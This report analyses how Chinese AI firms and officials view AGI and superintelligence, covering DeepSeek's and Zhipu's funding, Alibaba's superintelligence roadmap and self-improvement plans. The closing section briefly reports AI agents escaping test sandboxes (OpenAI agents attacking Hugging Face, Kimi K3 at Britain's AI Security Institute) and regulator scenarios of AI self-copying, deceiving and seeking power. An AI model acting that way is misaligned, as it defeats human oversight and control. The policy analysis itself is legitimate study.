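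He says he raised money to help keep the team. Share options are worth more to employees once outsiders have valued the company, and he told the May meeting that the first round had greatly reduced the risk of losing people. He also wanted chips, and said that spending all the money on them within six months would be ideal. He therefore had reasons connected with AGI for giving up the self-funding that had made DeepSeek unusual.

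### Does revenue pay for AGI research?

Anthropic's *2028* presents revenue as a way to fund research, whereas Liang presents it as a byproduct of research. The two positions are closer in practice. Liang says that DeepSeek may one day have to depend on revenue from business customers, and that if technical progress stopped, selling access to its existing models could support a listed company. Like Anthropic, he also prioritizes coding agents, and for a similar reason. He says the first purpose of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one.

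By his own figures, revenue may cover DeepSeek's costs as they stood in May, but the expansion he wants depends on investors. In May he estimated that about $1 billion a year from the API would roughly cover all of the company's costs, including research. By September he was telling investors that revenue had reached that annual rate, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. But he had hoped to spend as much as 20 billion yuan, or about $3 billion, on chips in 2026.

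The American labs have also relied on investors, and on a larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, while DeepSeek's two rounds come to about $23 billion. The main difference is that Liang says he will turn down a profitable product if it would distract from research, and his neglect of consumers in 2025 suggests that he means it. He has been able to afford this because he was rich and spent less. It is unclear whether he can keep doing it at several times the cost and with public shareholders.

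ChinaTalk compares Liang with Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google to get the computing power he needed and then found that he no longer had the deciding vote on what it built. Hassabis left Google in August 2026. Liang arranged his funding so that no investor could take that control from him. ChinaTalk also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, which sets Liang apart from many American lab leaders. Amodei also wants AGI, but unlike Liang, he tells investors and governments that it could go badly wrong.

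### How far one founder can speak for China

Liang's DeepSeek shows that a leading Chinese company can pursue AGI for its own sake and spend large sums on it, which contradicts the claim that Chinese developers care only about applications. But his views are poor evidence of what most of them think. He himself repeatedly tells investors that other companies build models to serve customers, while DeepSeek builds them to reach AGI. In 2024, Yu described DeepSeek as the only one of China's seven large-model start-ups to concentrate on research without consumer applications. ChinaTalk calls Liang "genuinely unusual" among the country's technology leaders.

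Liang Wenfeng's money explains much of the difference between him and other founders. They had to persuade investors from the start, and many of those investors wanted quick returns, which he could ignore. It is unclear from his example how many other founders would also have put AGI before revenue if they had a hedge fund behind them.

World Journal (世界新聞網) reports that most of DeepSeek's industrial investors wanted to use the technology in their own businesses, and that financial investors cared more about the valuation and their likely return. They accepted terms that DeepSeek would barely negotiate, which shows how badly they wanted shares but doesn't show that Chinese investors now agree with Liang about putting AGI before revenue either. The government's interest in him was similarly practical. Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping both met Liang in early 2025, but the AI Plus programme that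 followed still set its targets for adoption.

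## Alibaba's aim of superintelligence and the views of its rivals

Unlike Liang, Alibaba's leaders present serving customers and pursuing AGI as parts of the same strategy. Eddie Wu, who runs the group and its cloud business, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main aim. By September, his stated aim was superintelligence.

Wu had already mentioned AGI at the 2024 Apsara Conference, Alibaba's annual technology event in Hangzhou, where he said the industry was still in "the early stages of the AGI transformation" (Alibaba Cloud, 2024). His February statement to investors was stronger. When a Citigroup analyst asked on an earnings call how spending on AI would affect Alibaba's revenue and margins, Wu replied that "the pursuit of AGI is our primary objective", according to the transcript in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He reasoned that current uses of AI, such as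 search and content creation, exist because researchers kept extending what models can do, so extending it further should create more uses.

### The argument from wages

Wu also told the analysts that AGI could influence or even replace 50 per cent of the world's GDP, because pay for mental and physical work makes up around half of it. He defined AGI as AI that can "replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities". This wording comes from an interpreter, who began by mentioning unnamed studies and then restarted the sentence, so it is unclear whether the 80 per cent standard is Wu's own. *Alibaba’s Core Businesses Reignite Growth as AI Strategy Delivers Strong Results*, on Alibaba's news site Alizila, quotes his conclusion that AI would very likely become the world's largest industry.

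The figure for wages is about right, since the International Labour Organization puts labour income at slightly over half of world output. AI able to do most paid work would therefore be immensely useful, and a company might sensibly spend a lot for even a small chance of selling it. But AI companies wouldn't necessarily earn what workers earn now. Suppose a firm pays a translator 100 yuan for a job that AI can do for 5. The AI company gets 5 yuan, and the firm or its customers keep the other 95. If several companies offer equally good AI, competition will push even the 5 yuan down towards the cost of chips and electricity.

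Some of Wu's own remarks support this objection. He said on the same call that models from different companies were becoming harder to tell apart, and that he expected fierce competition to make margins in China different from those abroad. Liang's argument that greedy AI companies lose to modest ones relies on the same kind of competition.

AI could also have most of the abilities a job requires without replacing all the people who do it. If a nurse's job requires ten abilities and AI has eight of them, the hospital still needs nurses, though perhaps fewer. By September Wu was instead using 80 per cent to mean the share of people's routine work that AGI should take over, and an AI system could meet either standard without meeting the other.

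The size of the wage bill is also not evidence that anyone can build AGI, let alone soon, because it would be just as large if AGI were impossible. Anthropic's reported claim of a potential market worth more than $30 trillion is not evidence of this either.

### The roadmap of September 2025

Wu devoted much of his speech at the 2025 Apsara Conference to superintelligence. In the English text in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he calls AGI "a new beginning" and says achieving it "now appears inevitable". In his account, superintelligence goes beyond AGI and improves itself. He expects AI to reach it in three stages.

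In the first stage, which he calls the emergence of intelligence, AI learns from people. The internet had turned nearly all of humanity's written knowledge into data, and large models trained on it learned to converse and then to reason.

The second stage is autonomous action, which Wu thought the industry had reached by 2025. A person sets a goal, and the AI divides it into tasks and uses software or machines to carry them out. Agents were still mostly limited to short, standardised jobs, so he considered better coding a necessary step towards AGI. An agent that can write its own software doesn't have to wait for someone to build the tools it needs.

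In Wu's third stage, self-iteration, AI surpasses people. He thinks this requires raw data from the physical world, because most of the data AI has about that world is second-hand. In his example, a car company's managers plan next year's model using customer surveys and internal meetings, and an AI system given only the surveys can't do much better. He argues that with all the underlying data from the vehicles, it could design a far better car than any human team. He compares this with self-driving software, which moved from engineers' rules to learning directly from sensors.

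The other requirement is that AI learn by itself. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the supply of data and redesign their architecture. They would also change slightly with every interaction. Wu expects technological progress to accelerate sharply after that.

Qian treats this as a version of the Chinese theory that AI must improve itself through the physical world. But Wu's version needs fewer robots than Zhu's. Much of the raw data it needs could come from cars, factories and delivery networks, whose owners are the customers a cloud company wants.

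Wu's car example shows that better data would help AI design cars, but not that AI needs such data to improve itself. AI research consists largely of code, mathematics and experiments on computers, and he says in the same speech that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and coding because people have already written down the relevant knowledge.

ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first serious attempt by a major Chinese technology company to win people over to superintelligence, and a departure from the industry's usual caution. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) described a shift from the aspirations in Wu's 2024 speech to a concrete plan. The American consultancy Forrester (2025) was more interested in the cloud products and thought superintelligence might be a distant goal.

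Wu sounded more certain than Liang that AGI will come, but he gave no date for AGI or superintelligence, not even a wide range like Liang's. He repeated his general vision at an internet conference in Wuzhen that November. Zhang (2025), summarizing the speech, calls the middle stage AGI, but in September Wu had said the middle stage was the present one and AGI was still to come. Either Wu had changed the scheme or the reporter had simplified it.

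### What the vision does for a cloud company

On the February call, Wu named cloud computing as the clearest way to make money from AI. He expected data centres to produce 95 per cent of tokens, the words and pieces of words that models generate. Alibaba's cloud supplies computing power to run models, and Wu pointed out that every model has to run somewhere, whether its developer gives it away or keeps it private.

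In his September speech, Wu extended the comparison, calling tokens "the electricity of the future" and predicting that the world might have only five or six cloud platforms large enough to supply them. Alibaba intends to own one. He also wants Qwen to become the Android of AI, a free system on which other companies build. Giving Qwen away costs Alibaba less than it would cost a company that sells only models, because many users will rent Alibaba's servers to run it.

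By January 2026 the cloud division was aiming to capture 80 per cent of that year's growth in China's AI cloud market, according to 陳 (2026), in *阿里雲劍指2026*. The market research firm Omdia had put its share of that market at 35.8 per cent in the first half of 2025. Seventy per cent of business customers that used large models through an API also bought computing power. Even Moonshot, which competes with Qwen, trained its main models on Alibaba's cloud.

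Alibaba's spending plan fits both its aim of superintelligence and its cloud business. The company promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. Wu expected to spread this roughly evenly, at about 127 billion yuan a year. 陳 reports capital spending of 95 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, which is almost exactly on schedule. In September Wu promised to exceed the original sum, Zhang reported.

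The plan was a serious commitment, but we can't tell from it how strongly Wu believes in AGI. He said on the February call that 60 to 70 per cent of new demand was for inference, which means running finished models for customers. That demand alone could have justified new data centres. Alibaba had also bought back about $11 billion of its own shares in the nine months to December 2024, and management said buybacks would continue. If Alibaba's leaders had thought AGI was imminent and decisive, they would probably have put more of that money into research, though they couldn't have spent it freely on the best American chips.

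American cloud companies don't all make the same promise. In an interview published the day before Wu's February call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI milestones and proposed 10 per cent growth in the world economy as a better test. Microsoft nevertheless set up a superintelligence team that November. At Google, which also sells cloud computing, Hassabis was willing to forecast human-level AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) links the far larger spending of American cloud companies to hopes of AGI, but those companies also have paying customers to serve.

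Nadella's example suggests that a company can sell AI computing without making AGI its main goal, so Wu's choice is some evidence of what he wants. But he also had a business reason for it. Fortune (2025) credits Alibaba's turn towards AI with helping the company recover from years of turmoil, and a bold goal probably made that story more convincing to investors.

### A thousand times human thinking

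At the Apsara Conference on 22 September 2026, Wu measured the opportunity in thinking instead of wages. He estimated that machines do less than 3 per cent as much thinking as people and will eventually do 1,000 times as much as people, which would be an increase of more than 30,000-fold. He also expressed this forecast as a share, predicting that machines would do 99.9 per cent of cognitive work. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that he compared this with physical work, saying machines already do 99.9 per cent of it.

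Writing in the Chinese trade press, 李 (2026) points out in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that Wu's calculation comes close to a forecast of the AI industry's future market. But it is a forecast of volume, and prices may fall. If machine thinking grew 30,000-fold while the price of each unit fell to a ten-thousandth, revenue would only triple. Wu's parallel also gives reason to doubt that revenue would keep pace with volume, since the companies that make engines and sell fuel collect far less than 99.9 per cent of the world's income.

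A commentary in TMTPOST joked that Wu had found a "horsepower" for machine thinking. It compared the present with 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that turned only about 1 per cent of the heat from its coal into work. The engine was useful at coal mines, where fuel was cheap, and nothing about it suggested railways. Wu himself had likened AI coding to the light bulb, an early use of electricity, and thought the important products of machine intelligence had yet to appear.

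The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion in its current flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Wu wants them to handle longer and more complex tasks on the way to superintelligence, which remains the goal. He also introduced a chip, the Zhenwu V900, that Alibaba can link in clusters of up to 500,000, though mass production won't begin until early 2027. He wants Alibaba's data centres to have more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, which is still the only part of the vision with a date.

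Wu now claimed "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement. According to Alibaba (2026), Qwen3.8-Max spent a month designing experiments, checking data and diagnosing errors automatically. Over 33 cycles, its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. In a separate experiment, the model worked for more than 60 hours on part of a chip and reduced its area by 42 per cent.

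These are the company's own results. Li attributes the higher score to self-improvement, further training and other techniques together, so it is hard to tell how much the 33 cycles contributed. But if Alibaba's account is broadly right, it weakens Wu's argument from 2025, because the model improved through experiments inside a data centre, much as OpenAI and Anthropic expect, without the stream of raw physical data he considered essential. He may still be right that AI will need such data to surpass people in most fields.

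He also described the effect on people more gently than he had to investors in February 2025, when he talked of AGI replacing up to half of GDP. In 2026, at a conference that Alibaba runs with the local government, he said that machine intelligence was not a substitute for human intelligence. Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) reports his examples, including the camera, which took over making likenesses and freed painters to invent Impressionism. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 5.1 per cent that day, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026), but investors had also just heard about a new chip and strong demand.

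Other Alibaba leaders have emphasized different goals. Fortune reports that Jack Ma, the company's co-founder, told staff in April 2025 that Alibaba was not trying to make machines more like people, although he did want machines that think like people and do things people can't. In March 2026 the chairman, Joe Tsai, told the China Development Forum, a government-sponsored conference, that the ultimate goal of AI was not only to develop frontier models but to spread applications that benefit society, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. Tsai's statement doesn't contradict Wu's, but it is much closer to AI Plus.

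Alibaba's researchers also have to share computing power with its customers. According to ChinaTalk, Lin Junyang, who then led Qwen's technical work, said at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 that American labs could devote large amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while Chinese teams needed most of theirs to serve users.

### Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei

Brookings names Wu and Liang as exceptions in an industry that says little about AGI as a turning point in history. The other large companies also differ from one another. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, told the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, and argued in Shanghai that July that models were worthless without applications. The two views are consistent, because a company that expects to wait ten years for AGI needs something to sell in the meantime. But both remarks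 predate the reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026, and Li may since have shortened his estimate.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also stresses applications, though he thinks AI is already capable. He worked on agents at OpenAI before joining Tencent. In a June 2026 conversation, machine-translated in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026), he described current training methods as a "universal hammer" that works on any problem. Researchers used to need a separate method for each problem, such as playing Go or translating. Now that they have a general method, he finds it harder to choose problems worth solving. Tencent attracted him because its many products give an agent information about what a person wants and the tools it needs to act, such as a delivery service for ordering dinner.

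Yao thinks the basic method is already general, and someone with that view might care more about applications. He has also criticised Chinese research as too cautious. At AGI-Next he said that people in China prefer safer problems, meaning ones that others have already shown to be solvable.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a programme called Seed Edge in early 2025 for AGI research that is too long-term or uncertain for its ordinary projects. Qian reports that ByteDance considers world models one path to AGI. The company is also selling AI to consumers. Brookings describes a phone it launched with the manufacturer ZTE that has an assistant able to operate other apps by itself. ByteDance is rich enough to pursue both AGI research and consumer products without choosing between them as publicly as Liang has.

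Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, comes closest to the usual contrast between the two countries. In Qian's summary, he thinks Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence, while China uses AI to solve practical problems of development. Huawei has been less consistent, since it helped launch Wuhan's platform for general AI. Wu doesn't fit Ren's contrast either, because he wants superintelligence but argues for it in terms of wages, electricity and data centres.

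## Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax: research aims and the need for revenue

Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all say they want AGI. Alibaba can fund Eddie Wu's vision from its shopping and cloud businesses, but these three companies earn their money mainly from their own models, and none has a founder who could finance the work himself, as Liang did at DeepSeek. Published accounts from Zhipu and MiniMax show that revenue from customers covers only a small part of their research costs, so their founders also have to keep investors interested.

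### What Zhipu tells different audiences

Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2019. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is its co-founder and chief scientist, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. When the company listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, Zhang promised to "push the boundaries of AGI capabilities" and to make AGI "a genuine productive force". He also promised "fully independent, controllable" technology. Qiming Venture Partners, a Zhipu investor, published his statement in a press release, *China's AGI Pioneer and Leader Z.ai Listed on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026). Chinese officials often talk about productive forces and independent, controllable technology, so the statement could please them as well as shareholders.

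Zhipu was more careful in a report that the stock exchange requires. The company profile in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) says Zhipu wants large models to match or surpass people in language, reasoning, vision, hearing and tool use, but doesn't use the term AGI. Shareholders can check those five abilities more easily than AGI. A few lines later, the profile promises rapid revenue growth.

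In June Qinkai Zheng, a technical lead at Zhipu, told reporters that "our mission is to obtain AGI", according to The Standard's *After Anthropic shutdown, China's Z.ai closes frontier gap*. Zhipu planned to fund that mission with the proceeds of a second listing, in Shanghai. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Tang told staff in a letter on 11 July that Zhipu would spend the next two years on frontier research and would not seek short-term income from AI applications.

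Two days before the letter, Zhipu sold about $4 billion of new shares, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised on the sale. The buyers had already paid when Tang told his staff that quick profits could wait. On the first trading day after the letter, Zhipu's shares closed almost flat while other Chinese AI shares fell sharply, so the message doesn't seem to have put investors off. Tang was probably ruling out finished apps but not paid access to Zhipu's models, because that access was by then the company's main source of income.

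In late August Zhipu addressed shareholders again, in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), and linked AGI to income in a formula: "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". A more capable model can take on more valuable work, and the company earns more when customers use it more. Zhipu defines AGI here as the sum of human intelligence, which should eventually produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity, a standard hardly any human could meet.

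Zhipu also estimated the size of the market for each level of AI ability: about $100 billion for chatbots, $500 billion for coding, $5 trillion for professional knowledge work, and possibly $30 trillion for rebuilding operating systems and upgrading whole industries. The company warned that these estimates are rough and that nobody has independently verified them.

### The AGI-Next meeting

Two days after the January listing, Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted AGI-Next, a meeting of leading Chinese AI researchers in Beijing. The moderator asked the panel how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Alibaba's Lin Junyang said 20 per cent and called that very optimistic. Tencent's Yao Shunyu called the probability "quite high", but said China would have to solve its shortage of chip-making machines, find business customers who pay well, and take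 more risks in research.

Tang gave no number, but he acknowledged that China was behind in research, especially in company laboratories, and put his hopes in younger people who dare to take risks. In his own talk, he had warned that the gap with America "might still be widening". He said Chinese companies were doing well among open models, but most American models are closed, so this success could make the Chinese companies look stronger than they are.

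The question was about leading the industry, and nobody on the panel gives a date for AGI in ChinaTalk's abridged translation. Tang was sure, however, that a new way of training AI would emerge in 2026, perhaps through continual learning or better memory, though he admitted that someone else might find it first.

By June Zhipu sounded more confident. Its founder predicted that China would have a model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 within the year, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026). Bloomberg's analysts replied that such comparisons "don't stand up to scrutiny", given how much more money Anthropic has. Zhipu's models had improved since January, so the change of tone may have been sincere, but Tang was talking to fellow researchers in January, and in June the company was considering a very large share sale. In August Zhipu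 reported beating Fable 5 on one cybersecurity test and losing to it on another.

### Moonshot and MiniMax

Yang Zhilin, who founded and runs Moonshot, spent most of his AGI-Next talk on engineering. He wanted models to learn more from each piece of training data. He also wanted them to handle much longer texts, because an agent has to keep track of everything it has done. Moonshot's K2 model could make two or three hundred tool calls in a single task.

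Yang took his case for AGI from a conversation with his own chatbot, Kimi. He quoted it as answering that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. It is hard to tell how strongly Yang himself believes this, but he had at least considered the argument for stopping.

He also said that intelligence isn't like electricity, because one model's tokens aren't interchangeable with another's. Eddie Wu had called tokens the electricity of the future. Each man's comparison suits his business. A cloud company gains if customers care mostly about cheap and plentiful supply, while a start-up that sells one family of models needs them to care which model they use.

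Moonshot was still private then. At the end of 2025 Yang told staff that it had raised $500 million, held more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to list.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, says AGI is inherently multimodal. If he is right, the video and speech models MiniMax sells are also steps towards AGI. But Liang sees video generation as irrelevant to AGI. Qian reports that other Chinese companies have widely regarded MiniMax as purely commercial.

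In July 2026 Yan pledged to take no salary until MiniMax achieved AGI. The company was seeking about $2 billion at the time. Its share price had already fallen about 80 per cent, and it dropped another 17 per cent on 13 July. Forgoing a salary costs a founder little if most of his wealth is in shares, and someone would still have to decide when AGI had been achieved. Liang's investment of his own money in DeepSeek is much stronger evidence of belief. The Standard's *Chinas MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reports that by August MiniMax was telling investors that it aimed to extend the "performance-cost frontier". This means first making models good enough for complex work and then making them cheaper.

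### Who pays for the research

The table compares the two listed companies. MiniMax's figures come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and from *MiniMax H1 2026 Earnings Analysis* (2026). Zhipu's come from its own results, converted from yuan at the exchange rate used in those results. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. The adjusted loss excludes some items that don't reflect the running of the business.

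| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 400 per cent | 283 per cent |
| Gross profit | $37 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted loss | $292 million | $293 million |

Zhipu's gross profit would have paid for about 12 per cent of its research and development, and MiniMax's for about 7 per cent. Investors had to cover the rest. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about business, spent more on research relative to its revenue than Zhipu, which talks about relativity. MiniMax's reputation is therefore a poor guide to its spending, though the spending doesn't prove that it believes in AGI, since a purely commercial company also needs a competitive model.

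Zhipu has raised money three times since January. It received about HK$4.9 billion after costs from its listing, HK$31.4 billion in July and HK$39.3 billion in September, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. The total is nearly $10 billion, less than half of what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds. By the end of August Zhipu had spent all the listing money and about a third of the July money. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) explains that the September money came from both new shares and convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares.

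Investors' enthusiasm for Zhipu has fluctuated. The company sold shares at HK$116 in January, HK$1,588 in July and HK$714 in September. The price fell by more than half between July and September, yet the company could still raise $5 billion.

The largest share of the September money, 60 per cent, includes funding for the next GLM model, self-training research and computing power for inference, which serves customers. Wallstreetcn's article describes this share more narrowly, as a bet on recursive self-improvement. Another 15 per cent is for expansion and possible acquisitions, preferably of businesses that already have reliable customers, and 25 per cent is for working capital and the company's finances. No one outside Zhipu can tell how much will go to research that only makes sense if AGI is possible.

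Some companies gave up this kind of spending. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023 to build its own large models. In January 2025 he said the company would stop training the largest ones, which he thought only big companies could afford. 01.AI turned to smaller models and business software, and was soon building products on DeepSeek's models.

Allen Zhu (Zhu Xiaohu), a venture capitalist and well-known sceptic, was the investor Liang had called better suited to companies that make money fast. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Zhu said it had almost made him believe in AGI and that he would invest if DeepSeek took outside money. But he had changed his mind about one unusual company that was not then raising funds, which did not mean he was willing to finance years of losses at several others.

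### Why coding agents suit both purposes

Zhipu gives the fullest explanation of how one product can earn money and serve AGI research. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a computer can check much of a model's work without a person. Suppose an online shop is charging some buyers twice, and its owner asks an agent to fix the fault:

1. The agent reads the shop's code, finds a likely cause and changes it.
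2. It runs the tests, one of them fails, and it tries a different change.
3. The tests pass, and the owner pays for the tokens the agent used along the way.
4. Zhipu builds similar tasks for training and rewards the next model when it passes the tests.

A model trained this way learns to plan, detect its mistakes and keep working. Zhipu argues that these skills carry over to other long tasks, and cites its progress in finding security flaws in software.

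Customers also discover what the models can't do. Tang told AGI-Next that after Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users asked the model to write a playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single prompt. The result was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many realistic programming environments and trained its models in them.

In the first half of 2025 Zhipu got 85 per cent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers. A year later 86.5 per cent came from its online platform and API, which charge customers by use. The average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, while use grew more than 40-fold.

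Zhipu claims that every sharp rise in its revenue followed an improvement in its models, which would justify putting research first. Better models surely helped. But Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, a day after Anthropic disabled worldwide access to its most advanced models, so some new customers may have needed a replacement.

Sales could still divert Zhipu from its work on AGI. The company gave GLM-5.3-Flash a new design that makes it very cheap to run, and used a large cluster of Chinese chips to serve it. This helps customers, and Zhipu hopes to use the design in larger models, but chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time.

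### A model that trains its successor

In its August results Zhipu called its technical goal "Fully Self Training" and described the end state as recursive self-improvement. Each GLM model would train in environments that the previous one had built. The plan has three parts:

- **Data:** One model writes solutions and another reviews and tests them. The material that survives goes through further automatic checks, and people inspect samples.
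- **Environments:** Agents turn work that would take senior engineers several days into practice tasks. Other agents confirm that each task is solvable and look for loopholes that would let a model earn the reward without doing the work.
- **Infrastructure:** An agent running on GLM-5.3 helped engineers improve the software that runs GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips. Zhipu says this software became three times as fast as the first version.

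Zhipu had some reason to focus on environments. GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, but the company spent a month giving it more practice on long tasks. In Zhipu's own coding test, GLM-5.3 completed over 50 per cent more tasks than GLM-5.2. If practice tasks are this valuable, automating their production could speed up progress.

The results don't yet show an accelerating loop of improvement. Engineers and the agent improved the software together, and Zhipu doesn't estimate what the engineers would have achieved alone. It admits that building environments still takes considerable human work and that many engineers are still involved. Better evidence would be a series of models in which each needed less human work than the last, or produced a larger improvement in the same time.

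The plan also differs from the loop through the physical world that Zhang described shortly before the listing, because none of its three parts requires a robot. Zhipu may return to robots later, but the loop it is funding now runs in software, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code (code added to a shared project). Anthropic gave a similar share for May, but that doesn't mean MiniMax was three months ahead, because the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much of the research it does. An agent could write 800 of 1,000 new lines while a researcher makes all the scientific decisions, such as choosing the experiment and interpreting the result. Qian counts MiniMax among the companies trying to achieve recursive self-improvement, although MiniMax didn't use the term. On this evidence, it may only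 be a software company that uses coding agents heavily.

### How strongly do these companies believe?

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that he is an outlier because he thinks Chinese firms believe in AGI and recursive self-improvement more than most observers suppose. He pointed to DeepSeek's stated goal, Moonshot's goal of "AGI and globalization", and other labs' talk of self-improvement on earnings calls. He added that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can borrow American solutions to hard safety and security problems.

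The writer Afra Wang took nearly the opposite view in *Topology of "China AI"*, a 2025 interview with an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company. She suggested that Chinese founders talk about AGI because it brings prestige and government subsidies. The engineer agreed, and could name perhaps only Liang as a genuine believer. This is one person's opinion, given before Zhipu's listing and its self-training plan. Wang also said she used AGI to mean superintelligence, so a founder who expects AI to match people but not far surpass them would count as a believer by Chorzempa's standard but not by hers.

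A third possible view is that Chinese firms are AGI-pilled but not "ASI-pilled". *The Three AI Pills* (2026) makes this distinction in discussing AI policy generally, not China in particular. It argues that someone who fully accepts the prospect of superintelligence will want measures that require real sacrifices, while belief in AGI is enough to justify obviously useful measures that require little sacrifice. By this standard, an ASI-pilled company would give something up because superintelligence may be coming.

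Zhipu describes AI that goes well beyond the usual idea of AGI. Its definition covers all of human intelligence, and Tang said at AGI-Next that AI might one day be conscious. Its plans are less dramatic. It expects to move up from one market to the next, and it still releases the weights of leading models publicly, even to rivals. A company that expected self-improvement to give the winner a decisive lead would have a strong reason to keep its weights private. Zhipu says open release brings it users and feedback, which a company that is behind may need more than secrecy.

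Chorzempa's view therefore fits Zhipu well, since the company budgets for self-improvement as well as talking about it. His evidence is weaker for Moonshot, because its stated goal is no guide to what the company would sacrifice to reach it. It is weaker still for MiniMax, whose founder made his boldest promise while the share price was collapsing. The claim that these firms aren't ASI-pilled fits Zhipu's actions better than its statements.

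## Loss of control and "super intelligence" in Beijing's language in 2026

Chinese founders have commercial reasons to talk about AGI. Officials who warn that AI could escape human control have fewer, so their warnings are useful evidence of how seriously Beijing takes very capable AI. Few people would worry about losing control of a machine they thought nobody could build. But the warnings don't show when officials expect such a machine to arrive. Governments also plan for rare events, such as floods that come once in a century, and adding a warning to a policy document takes much less effort than building flood defenses.

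How strongly a warning suggests that an official believes in AGI also depends on the danger it describes. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop them, can happen well short of AGI. An AI agent doesn't need to be able to do most human work to break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face. Many Chinese warnings are about people who misuse AI, such as propagandists and spies. A warning about a future system that seeks power for itself is much stronger evidence of belief in AGI.

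Chinese regulators have warned about such systems since 2024. In 2026 similar warnings appeared in the Communist Party's main newspaper and its theory journal, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow down.

### The regulator's scenario

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI services, oversees the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. NDTV's *Explained*, which carries a Reuters report, traces the loss-of-control scenario to the framework's first edition, from September 2024. That edition does not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

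The 2025 edition added an earlier step, in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. This resembles the American idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI causes the leap by doing AI research, but the passage gives no cause. The regulator also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on its website later explained that the principle addressed risks to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

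The State Council had issued AI Plus, which set targets for the use of agents, a month before the 2025 edition. Officials evidently saw no conflict between spreading agents through the economy and planning for AI that might one day compete with people for control. They may have thought such competition was far off, or that good rules would prevent it.

The regulator's next update, published on 14 September 2026, describes AI as increasingly able to perform tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026). AI systems could already do all of this to some degree, so the update is better evidence of concern about current agents than of a belief that AGI is near. Chinese regulators also had a domestic example, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute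 in August.

### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* published an interview on superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. The interviewer, *People's Daily* commentator Peng Fei, began with the enthusiasm for general AI (通用人工智能) and then turned to "super AI". Because he contrasted the two, he probably used "general AI" to mean AGI rather than an ordinary chatbot.

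In the Chinese text (人民日报, 2026), Zeng treats privacy leaks and false information as problems that developers can manage by repeatedly attacking, defending and testing their models. He thinks the real long-term challenge is to align superintelligence with human expectations. Developers now train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. Since such a system might be self-aware, he would prefer it to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, not just follow values instilled by people. This is a surprising view to find in a Party newspaper. The developers in Wuhan, by contrast, wanted to give their AI values in advance, partly to protect the Party's priorities.

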